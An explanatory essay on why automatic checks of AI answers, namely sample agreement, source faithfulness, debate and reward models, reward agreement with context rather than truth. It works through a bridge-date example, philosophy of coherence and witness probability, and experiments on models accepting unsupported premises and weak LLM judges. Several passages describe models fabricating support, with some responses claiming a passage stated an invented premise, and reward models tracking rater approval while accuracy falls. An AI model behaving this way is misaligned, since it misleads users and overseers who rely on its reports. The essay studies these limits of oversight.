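# When AI Checks Mistake Agreement with Context for Truth

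## Truth, agreement with context, and four kinds of check

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text whether or not it is true. Developers therefore run automatic checks that score each answer, and use the scores to discard poor answers or train better models. Most of these checks compare an answer with a document, the model's other answers, an opponent's arguments, or patterns learned from earlier ratings. Few compare it with the world itself. An answer can agree with all of that other material and still be false.

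A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) accordingly treats a model as a probability distribution over whole outputs and an answer as one draw from it. Such a draw is a sampled answer, and the same question asked twice can produce two different ones. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses the term parametric knowledge for what the weights store from training, as opposed to information in the model's input. Training often includes rewards, which are numbers attached to answers. The training procedure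 changes the weights so that answers with high rewards become more probable.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1936, but a web page gives the year as 1932. A user who has made the same mistake asks a chatbot why the bridge opened in 1932, and the chatbot's search tool retrieves that page. The chatbot replies that the bridge opened in 1932 because the city wanted to replace an overcrowded ferry. The reply agrees with both the question and the page, but the year is wrong.

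The context of a check is everything available to it besides the answer it scores. This can include the question, any documents, the transcript, a reference answer (the answer a grader treats as correct), or other answers by the same model. A premise is a statement assumed in the context, whether or not it is true. Here the year 1932 is a false premise of both the page and the question, so the question has a false presupposition.

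### Truth, coherence and faithfulness

For the bridge, truth means agreement between a statement and how the world is. Philosophers call this view the correspondence theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* includes Bertrand Russell's 1912 version: "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact". The year 1936 is correct because of what happened at the bridge that year, no matter how many web pages give a different year.

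Defining truth as correspondence specifies what an answer has to match, but not how the facts influence the answer, as Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. In Reynolds's example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a language model that has only learned what such reports look like. But the instrument has calibration logs and standards that can expose an error.

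Coherence is how well statements fit and support one another, whether or not they are true. For example, a story in which the bridge opened in 1932, the ferry closed that autumn and the mayor of 1932 cut the ribbon is highly coherent. Accounts of coherence differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* covers consistency, entailment and mutual explanatory support, and the dispute over whether truth itself is a kind of coherence. Chacón Sartori (2026) writes in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that one can assess coherence without reference to external reality, while grounding requires a comparison with facts.

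Faithfulness is the degree to which a source supports an answer, and factual accuracy is the degree to which the answer's claims are true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, noting that a summary can contain correct information that the article lacks. In *Ragas* (2023), a set of automatic measures for systems that retrieve documents, a language model splits the answer into statements, and the faithfulness score is the number of supported statements divided by the total. An answer consisting only of "the bridge opened in 1932" scores 1 against the false page, while an answer giving only the correct year scores 0.

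Truth and agreement with context often go together in practice. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that summarization systems had added from outside the article was erroneous, so for those systems a lack of support was a strong sign of falsehood. Staying within a document and answering correctly from memory are still different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured both for models of late 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on staying within a supplied document and 57.1% on factual questions answered from memory, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. Both tests are labeled "factuality", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping classifications and terms that are not yet settled in the field.

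Even a definition of hallucination that aims at factual accuracy can depend on agreement with the context. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes two criteria for calling an answer a hallucination. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains even one claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. The second criterion, as intended, accepts true details that a short reference omits. But if the reference answer for the bridge is wrongly given as "1932", the correct answer, 1936, contradicts it and counts as a hallucination under both criteria.

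### Two worlds with the same context

The bridge case is an instance of a general argument. The score s(C, y) depends only on the context C and the answer y.

1. Imagine two possible worlds. In the 1936 world, the bridge opened in 1936 and the author of the web page made a mistake. In the 1932 world, the bridge opened in 1932 and the page is correct.
2. The page has the same wording in both worlds, and the user types the same question. C is therefore the same.
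3. Let y be the answer "the bridge opened in 1932". It is false in the 1936 world and true in the 1932 world.
4. Since C and y are the same in both worlds, s(C, y) is the same number in both.
5. A developer sets a cutoff above which answers pass. If y passes, a false answer gets through in the 1936 world. If y fails, the developer loses a true answer in the 1932 world.

Changing the cutoff only changes which of the two errors occurs. A middling score such as 0.5 may fairly express doubt, but it is the same in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. A more skilled scorer would not help either, because the argument assumes nothing about how the scorer produces the score.

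When the scorer is a language model, the argument applies only to pairs of worlds that match in the scorer's training as well as in the context. The model's parametric knowledge is part of the function s, and that knowledge came from text written in one world or the other. For a famous bridge, the 1936 world would contain thousands of texts with the right year, so a model trained on them would be a different scorer from one trained in the 1932 world. Matching pairs are easy to find for an obscure bridge with one web page.

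Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove closely related results about how a model answers and how it learns. Their example is a question about the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. An honest model reports the study's conclusion if the study exists and abstains if it doesn't. Suppose honesty means giving the right response with probability at least 1 − ε. A model given only the question produces each response with the same probability whether or not the study exists. To be honest in both cases, it would have to report the conclusion and abstain, each with probability at least 1 − ε. This is impossible for any ε below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

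Retrieved documents could in principle let a model behave differently in the two worlds. Mason and Anand's second theorem concerns whether training can teach it to. They assume that the supervisor has a limited verification budget and that checking the fabrication would exceed it. The supervisor then observes the same things in both worlds and gives the same rewards, so training can't teach the model to behave differently. The result does not apply when the supervisor can check the fabrication within its budget.

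Mason and Anand show that adding judges to a stack gains nothing if each one receives only what the previous one passed on. They exempt arrangements in which a later judge returns to the original material or gets additional evidence. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) quantifies a similar limit. If a model's error rate is α and a share c of its errors lies in a blind spot common to all the critics, adding more such critics cannot bring the remaining error rate below αc. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong and a fifth of those errors lie in the shared blind spot, at least 2% of answers stay wrong however many critics a developer adds.

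Mason and Anand's remedy is to give the judge more than text. They export the entropy of each token, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities at that point, and use it to detect fabrications. Across four models it scored 0.757 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was reversed for invented citations, because the models produced fake references with more confidence than real ones. Entropy gives the judge information about the model, which can be useful, but nothing about the bridge beyond what the model has already learned.

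### How often such a score can still be right

A score of context and answer can still be useful. Suppose that pages of this sort have the right opening year in 95 cases out of 100. A check that accepts whatever year is on the page will be right in those 95 cases and wrong in the other five. It still cannot distinguish the 1936 world from the 1932 world. A developer who tests the check on ordinary pages will see excellent results but learn little about how it performs when the page is wrong.

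Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as I(X; Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty the visible input removes. Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed this ceiling. If 1932 and 1936 are equally likely before the model reads a page, the uncertainty is one bit. A page that is right 95% of the time removes about 0.71 of that bit, and one that is right half the time removes nothing. Retrieval and tools raise the ceiling by adding relevant information to the input, and Majumdar says that for factual questions, enough context could in principle raise it to 1.

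Evidence suggests that real contexts usually help. Augenstein reports that documents retrieved in practice rarely conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, and that artificial test sets exaggerate the importance of such conflicts. *KScope* (2025) compared nine models on four datasets and found that supporting context clearly raised the share of questions on which models were consistently correct. Coherence can also carry information. In experiments reported in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a very small model judged solutions by the far stronger GPT-5. Deceptive solutions fooled the small model when it graded them directly, but a measure of how well solutions fitted together gave the honest ones higher scores. The paper presents these results as preliminary.

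*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes much further than the two-worlds argument allows in claiming that no amount of tuning by reward can give a model built for coherence the capacity to track truth. A reward can itself depend on the world, and then the weights trained on it depend on the world too. Reynolds discusses training in which a model's code must pass tests or its proofs must satisfy a proof checker. Corrections made against such targets shape the finished model, even though it cannot register a fact that changes after training ends.

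The scorer's own memory can help or hurt, depending on the task. A judge whose weights store the year 1936 may catch the error on the page. But when grading a summary of that page for faithfulness, the same judge may mark down a faithful summary for repeating the error. *Task Matters* (2025) warns of this kind of bias in LLM judges, the language models that developers use as graders.

### Four kinds of check

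It is therefore useful to ask how a fact about the world could influence a check's score. Four kinds of check are in wide use or under active study, and they differ in this respect.

| Check | What it compares | How facts about the world could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | An answer with other answers sampled from the same model to the same question | Through training text, as parametric knowledge, and through any document in the input |
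| Faithfulness to a source | The claims in an answer with a document or reference answer | Through the author of the source, if that author got the facts right and the source is still current |
| Debate before a judge | The arguments for one answer with the arguments for a rival answer | Through what the debaters and the judge know, and through any evidence the judge can verify |
| Reward models | An answer with patterns learned from earlier ratings or correctness labels | Through whatever the people or programs behind those ratings knew or looked up at the time |

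Agreement among samples, often called self-consistency, is the most closed of the four checks. Reynolds expects it to help where a model's reasoning lacks internal convergence, and argues that an external check needs a signal from outside the process that produced the convergence. Drawing more samples about the bridge reveals more about the model's probabilities but adds no new record of the opening.

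A faithfulness check does bring in a record if retrieval works. Reynolds lists ways retrieval can fail while appearing to succeed. An outdated index supplies a record from the wrong time, a document cut in the wrong place supplies half a record, and a search by similar wording supplies a passage that only resembles the answer. The bridge page is a simpler failure, because retrieval worked but its author was wrong.

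In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or an LLM judge picks the winner. The result depends heavily on what knowledge the judge can use. *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines a related method in which one model defends a claim through several rounds of challenge by another. In theory, if a false claim has at most probability q of surviving each round, it has at most probability q^T of surviving T rounds. With q at 0.5, the limit after five rounds is about 3%. This guarantee does not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. The method did well on hard chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the claim. But a verifier whose only information about the bridge is the false page has no grounds for challenging 1932 in any round, so q stays close to 1 and more rounds help little.

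Developers train a reward model to score answers, usually from human preferences or from labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. Its scores depend on the facts only as far as those preferences or labels did. Reynolds notes that a system can track its raters' approval accurately while its statements become less accurate. A rater who has only the user's question and the retrieved page will probably approve of the ferry story, but one who looks up the opening in the city's records will reject it, and that label then gives the reward model some information about what happened in 1936.

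## When agreement is evidence of truth

A developer asks a chatbot five times when the bridge opened, gets 1932 every time, and decides to trust the answer. The developer is treating agreement as evidence of truth, which requires no particular view of what truth is. Philosophers similarly distinguish two theories. On the coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true because it fits into some specified set of propositions. On the coherence theory of justification, or coherentism, a person has good reason to hold a belief because it fits their other beliefs, but its truth may still depend on whether it corresponds to the facts. Erik Olsson writes in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that modern coherentists typically hold only the theory of justification, and that many of them still regard coherence as a sign of truth.

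### Coherent stories and the world outside them

Bertrand Russell objects to the coherence theory of truth in his 1912 chapter *Truth and Falsehood*. An imaginative novelist might invent a past for the world that fits everything people now know but differs from what happened. If coherence were truth, both pasts would be true, although they contradict each other. Russell also argues that coherence presupposes logic. Two propositions cohere when both can be true, so anyone who tests for coherence already relies on the law of contradiction and cannot use the test to establish it.

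Coherence theorists can answer the objection about the novel by restricting which set of propositions counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions that use what people would believe at the limit of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe. These sets may well exclude the novel, but someone checking an answer about a bridge can't consult either one and has only a web page and a transcript.

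Russell accepted coherence as evidence of truth. In the 1912 chapter, he calls it an important test once we know some truths. In *My Philosophical Development*, he accepts a "coherence theory of probability", in which facts and the causal principles connecting them support one another. But in *The Analysis of Mind*, he also insists that people must test beliefs by observation, because a fairy tale can be consistent too.

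Coherentists about justification face a similar difficulty. Critics ask how the internal fit of a set of beliefs could be any guide to the world outside it (the isolation objection). They add that for any coherent system there is conceivably another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. For example, changing the year and the mayor in the story of the bridge produces a second story that is just as coherent.

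Laurence BonJour, whose 1985 book is a leading defense of coherentism, gave a special role to "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", which people simply find themselves having, for example when they look out of a window. An invented system of beliefs would have to absorb a steady supply of these, so it probably would not stay coherent for long. Paul Thagard's version of coherentism similarly treats observation reports as somewhat acceptable on their own. On some understandings of this special role, Olsson's entry classifies such theories as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little support from elsewhere. The reply is reasonable for people because they keep making new observations. A saved web page and a chatbot's answer receive no new observations that could disturb their agreement.

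Donald Davidson argued instead that a person's beliefs cannot be mostly false. Bueno (2005), in *Davidson and Skepticism*, attributes to him the premises that the objects of a belief are its causes and that the nature of belief makes most beliefs true. Roughly, an interpreter has to work out what a stranger's words are about from what prompts them, so a stranger who says a certain word whenever it rains probably has beliefs about rain. Bueno denies that this answers the skeptic. Even if Davidson is right, someone whose beliefs are mostly true can still have the wrong year for one bridge. Beliefs are also connected to the world by their causes, which nobody can determine from the coherence of a text. Davidson later doubted that his view was a coherence theory at all.

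### Witnesses who tell the same story

C. I. Lewis made the best-known case for agreement as evidence in 1946. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence on its own, and the story may have been improbable beforehand, but the witnesses' agreement makes it highly probable because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories. Lewis compared false witnesses agreeing by chance to drawing one marble at a time from a huge collection and getting the single white marble every time.

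Lewis thought that agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth only if each witness has some credibility. But BonJour argued that even if no single report deserved any trust, enough agreement among independent witnesses would eventually have only one explanation, which is that they are telling the truth.

Probability theory can settle this dispute if one accepts a standard reading of its terms. Let A be the story, and let E1 and E2 be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth or falsehood of A is fixed, one report does not change the probability of the other. Bayes's theorem then gives

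P(A | E1, E2) / P(not-A | E1, E2) = [P(A) / P(not-A)] × [P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A)] × [P(E2 | A) / P(E2 | not-A)].

The last two factors are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a report is if A is true than if A is false. A witness with no credibility has a ratio of 1, because their report doesn't change the probability of A. Multiplying ones gives 1, so agreement among a thousand such witnesses doesn't change it either. Michael Huemer published a first version of this argument in 1997, and Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

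Huemer later decided that the argument does not refute coherentism. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper, explains that the independence condition was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker condition is enough for the coherentist. Under this condition, given that the first witness asserts A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. In an extreme case, each witness asserts A half the time whether or not it is true, but the two always respond alike when A is true and always differ when it is false. One report alone is then no evidence for A, while two reports prove it. But two failures to assert A also prove it. Huemer shows that the weaker condition always has some consequence of this kind.

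Huemer solves this by redefining a worthless witness as one whose assertion changes nothing when the other witness does not concur. This removes the odd consequence but seems to give Lewis most of what he wanted. Suppose two concurring reports raise the probability of A and a lone report leaves it unchanged. Someone who has heard one witness and is still waiting for the other should already raise the probability a little, because the other may concur. Each witness therefore has some credibility by the original definition. In an earlier review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) admitted that it was unclear how a coherentist could justify assuming the required correlation.

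Other replies depend on what information a report carries. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, defends coherentism against the requirement of individual credibility. Olsson's entry describes Roche's reading of BonJour, on which a witness lacks credibility if a claim has a 50% probability after the report. But a report that raises a claim's probability from 10% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 90%. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the impossibility does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details, such as a green hat that two witnesses might both mention even if their verdicts are worthless. These replies matter for coherentism as a philosophical theory, but it remains safer for anyone scoring answers to ask first whether each source is reliable.

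### Five witnesses, or one source repeated five times

Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bridge opened before 1935. Each is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true, and all five say yes. If they are independent, each yes has probability 0.7 when the right answer is yes and 0.3 when it is no. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(0.7 / 0.3)^5 ≈ 69.

Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

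Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all five are repeating a single source, perhaps the same web page, which is itself right 70% of the time. Five yeses can come from five separate judgments or from one judgment repeated, and the two routes add up:

- If the right answer is yes: 0.8 × 0.7^5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.1345 + 0.1400 = 0.2745.
- If the right answer is no: 0.8 × 0.3^5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0019 + 0.0600 = 0.0619.

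The ratio is 0.2745 / 0.0619, or about 4.4, so the probability that the right answer is yes is 4.4 / 5.4, or about 82%. Five independent witnesses would almost never all be wrong, so when the right answer is no, about 97% of unanimous yeses come from the shared source. Even a 1% chance of a shared source would cut the ratio from 69 to 32.

More witnesses do not repair the damage, as the table shows for a starting probability of 50%.

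| Witnesses, all saying yes | Ratio if independent | Probability of yes | Ratio with a 20% chance of one source | Probability of yes | Probability that they share a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 2.3 | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.7 | 92.7% | 5.1 | 83.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 69 | 98.6% | 4.4 | 81.6% | 59% |
| 10 | 4,784 | 99.98% | 2.7 | 73.0% | 90% |
| 20 | about 23 million | over 99.99% | 2.3 | 70.1% | 99.7% |

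After three witnesses agree, further agreement lowers the probability that they are right. Twenty independent people who are each right 70% of the time should produce about six dissenters. If all twenty agree, they probably all read the same page, and their agreement is only as reliable as that page, which is 70%.

A dissenter would make yes more likely. If four witnesses say yes and one says no, and copying is perfect, they cannot all be repeating one source. The ratio is then (0.7 / 0.3)^3, or 12.7, and the probability of yes is 92.7%, well above the 82% when all five say yes.

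### Condorcet's juries

The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, dates from 1785 and applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters are right independently of one another, all with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. The figure for five is lower than the 98.6% above because it includes split votes.

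In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain why real groups rarely meet the condition of independence. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but common causes can still lead them to make the same mistakes. Jurors hear the same lying witness, scientists learn the same methods, and a hot room impairs everyone's judgment. One can restore independence by holding all the common causes fixed and considering each set of circumstances separately. But in some of those circumstances the evidence is misleading, and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If misleading evidence reduces each voter's accuracy to 30%, a majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time, and the majority of a larger group is right even less often.

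Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace Condorcet's assumption with a weaker one, that circumstances are more likely to favor the truth by a given amount than to mislead by the same amount. Under this assumption, large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups", as they put it in an earlier paper (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012). As a group grows, its reliability rises toward a limit, which is the probability that circumstances favor the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral.

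In the witness example, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit of 94% as the crowd grows. The witnesses are independent 80% of the time, and the majority of a huge independent crowd is almost always right. The other 20% of the time, everyone repeats one source that is right 70% of the time, which adds 14 points. But when a huge crowd is unanimous, it is right only 70% of the time, because a crowd that large almost never agrees completely unless everyone had the same source. A developer who measures the average accuracy of majority answers could easily miss this drop.

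The limit does not apply to a group that can keep producing new evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Even then, something in the patient's physiology might spoil every test.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

The witnesses so far have all made the same statement, but a check more often compares different statements that support one another, such as the date of the opening, the closing of the ferry and the name of the mayor. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making such a set more coherent can make it less likely to be true. Olsson's entry illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. One source reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly, which fit together badly. A third reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. But the three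 statements together cannot be more probable than the first two, because the third could also be false.

Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this comparison leaves out the evidence of the reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any reports Tweety has a 1% chance of being a penguin, 0.1% of being another flightless bird, 48.9% of being a bird that flies, 49% of being some other animal that cannot fly, and 1% of being some other animal that can. The probability that the first two statements are both true is then 1.1%, and the probability that all three are true is 1.0%, as Klein and Warfield would predict. Now let each statement come from an independent source that is right 80% of the time. After two reports, the first two statements have a joint probability of 4.3%. After the third, all three have a joint probability of 14%. The larger story is more probable because another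 independent report supports it. If one author had added the penguin just to make the story fit, the extra detail would not have raised the probability in this way.

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no numerical measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherence means a higher probability of truth when other things are equal. Their results hold even when every source has some credibility and the reports are conditionally independent. The proofs assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the sources report, and they require a particular reading of "other things equal".

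Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three propositions, one of which is more likely to be true when the sources' reliability is low and the other when it is high. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent is therefore less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

Olsson used the simpler case of two witnesses who both report A, and varied A's prior probability. The following model shows how the order can flip. Each witness is reliable with probability r, and a reliable witness always tells the truth. An unreliable one asserts A at random, with a probability equal to A's prior probability.

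| Chance that each witness is reliable | Claim with a prior of 10%, after two reports | Claim with a prior of 50%, after two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 69% |
| 60% | 97% | 94% |

Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the reported statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It gives the surprising claim a coherence of 10 and the ordinary one a coherence of 2. This ranking is wrong when the witnesses are poor, because the surprising claim is then less probable than the ordinary one, but the opposite ranking would be wrong when the witnesses are good. Another popular measure, the overlap between the statements, equals 1 whenever the witnesses agree completely, so it cannot rank these two cases. Olsson's theorem does not apply to measures that are uninformative in this way, but Bovens and Hartmann's result does.

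Huemer's replies concern the assumptions. If one witness makes the same statement twice, the reports have the same content as if two witnesses had each made it once, but only the two witnesses provide real support. Huemer concludes that either coherence depends partly on where the reports come from, or it does not always add support. This reply is persuasive, and it counts against any score based only on the text of the reports. Huemer also argues that a fair comparison should hold the prior probability of each statement fixed, which would rule out comparing a claim with a 10% prior to one with a 50% prior. With those probabilities fixed, Shogenji's measure does favor the set that is more likely to be true before any reports arrive. Olsson warns in his entry that holding more and more things fixed may make coherence track truth by definition.

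Defenders of coherence can also settle for less than a guarantee. Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, rank sets by coherence but allow some pairs to go unranked. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability under almost all established measures. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, report a measure that tracks truth better than the alternatives and argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is missing. These results support using coherence as a rule of thumb for credible, independent sources. Incoherence is easier to interpret, since two contradictory answers cannot both be true.

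### The conditions for trusting agreement

Agreement is good evidence when each source is somewhat reliable on its own, the sources' errors are sufficiently independent, and there are many possible wrong answers but few right ones.

Agreement is evidence of truth only when the witnesses are reliable on the question at hand. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before five independent witnesses all say it is true. If each witness is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, the probability stays at 50%, and if each is right only 40% of the time, it falls to 12%. A model may be reliable about famous bridges but worse than chance about a bridge that a popular web page describes incorrectly.

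Whether answers are independent depends on where they came from. Five samples from one model share the same weights, and different companies' models may have learned from the same pages, so the correlation between their errors needs to be measured. Agreement can be evidence without total independence. In the table above, agreement among three witnesses with a 20% chance of a shared source raised the probability from 50% to 83.5%, although agreement among twenty such witnesses raised it no more than a single witness did.

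The number of ways to be wrong explains Lewis's marble example. If eleven opening years are equally likely beforehand, each witness is right 70% of the time, and mistakes are spread evenly over the ten wrong years, then a year named by two independent witnesses is 98% likely to be right. If they agreed on a yes-or-no question with even odds, their answer would be 84% likely to be right. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that with several options, voters don't need to be right more than half the time for the right option to win. If voters independently pick the right year 20% of the time and each wrong year 8% of the time, a large enough group will almost certainly give the right year the most votes.

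That advantage disappears when mistaken witnesses tend to give the same answer. There are still eleven possible years and two independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time, but now imagine that every mistaken witness says 1932 whenever the bridge did not open that year. If both witnesses say 1932, the probability that they are right is only 35%.

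## What models do with false premises and false documents

A model can get the wrong year for the bridge from a user whose question assumes it, a page retrieved by a search tool, or another AI system working on the same task. The model can then rely on the year, object to it or ignore it. In most experiments from 2026, models usually relied on false information like this, and they did so more readily when it helped them produce an answer.

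### Why people accept each other's premises

A user can give a model a false date without asserting it. The question "Why did the bridge open in 1932?" makes little sense unless the bridge opened in 1932. Linguists call such background assumptions presuppositions. *Let's CONFER* (2025) explains that presuppositions tend to survive when a sentence is negated or turned into a question, while its ordinary consequences disappear. For example, "The city regrets opening the bridge in 1932", "The city doesn't regret opening the bridge in 1932" and "Does the city regret opening the bridge in 1932?" all presuppose that the bridge opened in 1932.

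In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis (not the C. I. Lewis who wrote about witnesses) wrote that when a remark requires a presupposition nobody has established, listeners normally adopt it on the spot unless someone objects. He called this accommodation. For example, if a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the station, her listeners accept that she has a sister without asking for proof.

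A model that challenges too many premises is also a nuisance. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson notes that people discussing a patient's prognosis don't ordinarily ask whether the biopsy really took place. Larson complains that language models often keep questioning whether there was a diagnosis at all, and so work on a different problem from the one the user had in mind.

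Accepting a premise can also be correct reasoning. Suppose a user writes that the bridge opened in 1932 and the ferry closed five years later, then asks when the ferry closed. The right answer is 1937, because it follows from the premise and the user is free to set one. It becomes a problem if someone later repeats 1937 as a fact about the ferry without saying that it depends on the premise.

### Models object less to a premise they can use

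*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept an unsupported premise when they can calculate with it. Madiraju took questions from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, and added to each a premise that the problem did not support. A usable premise supplied a number, such as Jones selling each item for $3. An inert premise, such as Jones being born in Ohio, gave the model nothing to calculate with. Both versions asked for the total in dollars.

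The premise concerned either a person named in the problem or someone absent from it, which made four combinations with 150 items in each. Four open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) answered every item. Madiraju recorded whether each response flagged the question as unanswerable and whether it committed to an answer. A response could do both, by hedging and then answering, or neither. The table shows how the rates changed from inert to usable premises.

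| Model | Flagged, person in problem | Answered, person in problem | Flagged, person absent | Answered, person absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% → 55% | 37% → 55% | 87% → 64% | 29% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% → 47% | 47% → 75% | 69% → 55% | 28% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% → 74% | 19% → 40% | 91% → 79% | 19% → 28% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% → 79% | 23% → 49% | 92% → 84% | 23% → 39% |

Flagging fell by 8 to 30 points and answering rose by 9 to 37 points. All 16 differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model of each family.

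The responses about Jones show how specific the effect is. Given the premise about Ohio, the model wrote that it could not determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. Given the premise about the price, it multiplied 14 items by $3 and answered 42. The problem omitted the price in both cases, but the model treated this as an obstacle only when it had no number to use instead.

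Madiraju uses "validity" in the title to mean support by the source, and notes that the premises were invented but not shown to be false. No instruction in the main experiment told the models to reject premises from the question, so $42 is a legitimate conditional answer, a point on which Madiraju cites David Lewis. The experiment shows that whether models check at all depends strongly on whether they have usable material, not that they fail a check they had to perform. This is harmless when a user stipulates a price, but a retrieved page or another agent should not get to set the terms of the question.

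Two follow-up experiments are harder to explain as politeness. In one, Madiraju presented a missing fact as either a question or a premise, using mathematics problems and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The smallest Gemma model flagged 95% of the SQuAD items when the question asked for the missing fact and 53% when it asserted the fact. Both Qwen models flagged nearly everything on SQuAD, so the result there rests on one model. Some responses also claimed that the passage stated the invented premise. A model could answer as if the premise were true without making that claim, which would mislead anyone who read the answer without the passage.

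In the other follow-up, Madiraju either deleted one intermediate number in a chain of reasoning or replaced it with a wrong one, then let the same small Gemma model continue. The model could have checked the wrong number against the problem. When the change came late in the chain, the model reached the correct answer 98% of the time after a deletion but 35% of the time after a replacement. When it came early, the figures were 42% and 19%. The model flagged only 34% of the wrong numbers. This is the best evidence in the paper that the habit extends to falsehoods as well as unsupported premises, although it comes from a single model.

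As a remedy, Madiraju also had that model label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions the model correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested only this prompt, so a better one might well work.

There are other reasons for caution. The problems are artificial. Software scored the responses by looking for phrases, and an audit of 40 responses found that the first scoring rule had missed many answers, mostly to questions with usable premises. Correcting the rule made the effect larger, but 40 responses are too few to rule out further bias. The largest model tested has 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

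### The same models as judges

A separate judge might catch invented premises that the answering model accepts. Madiraju gave the four models worked solutions and asked them to judge whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained a plausible but invented supporting fact. The table shows how often each judge marked a solution as invalid.

| Judge | Intact solution | Step deleted | Fact invented |
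|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

Madiraju predicted that judges would be more lenient toward invented facts than toward gaps, as the models were when they answered questions. The prediction failed. The three smaller judges treated both faults alike, and one of them simply called 148 of 150 solutions valid. The largest judge was much better at spotting invented facts than missing steps.

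The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. A reader can often infer the missing step, and the judges were asked only whether the answer followed, which makes these rates less alarming. The solutions with an invented fact are more relevant to truth, and even the best judge passed about 71% of them.

### Questions that people really ask

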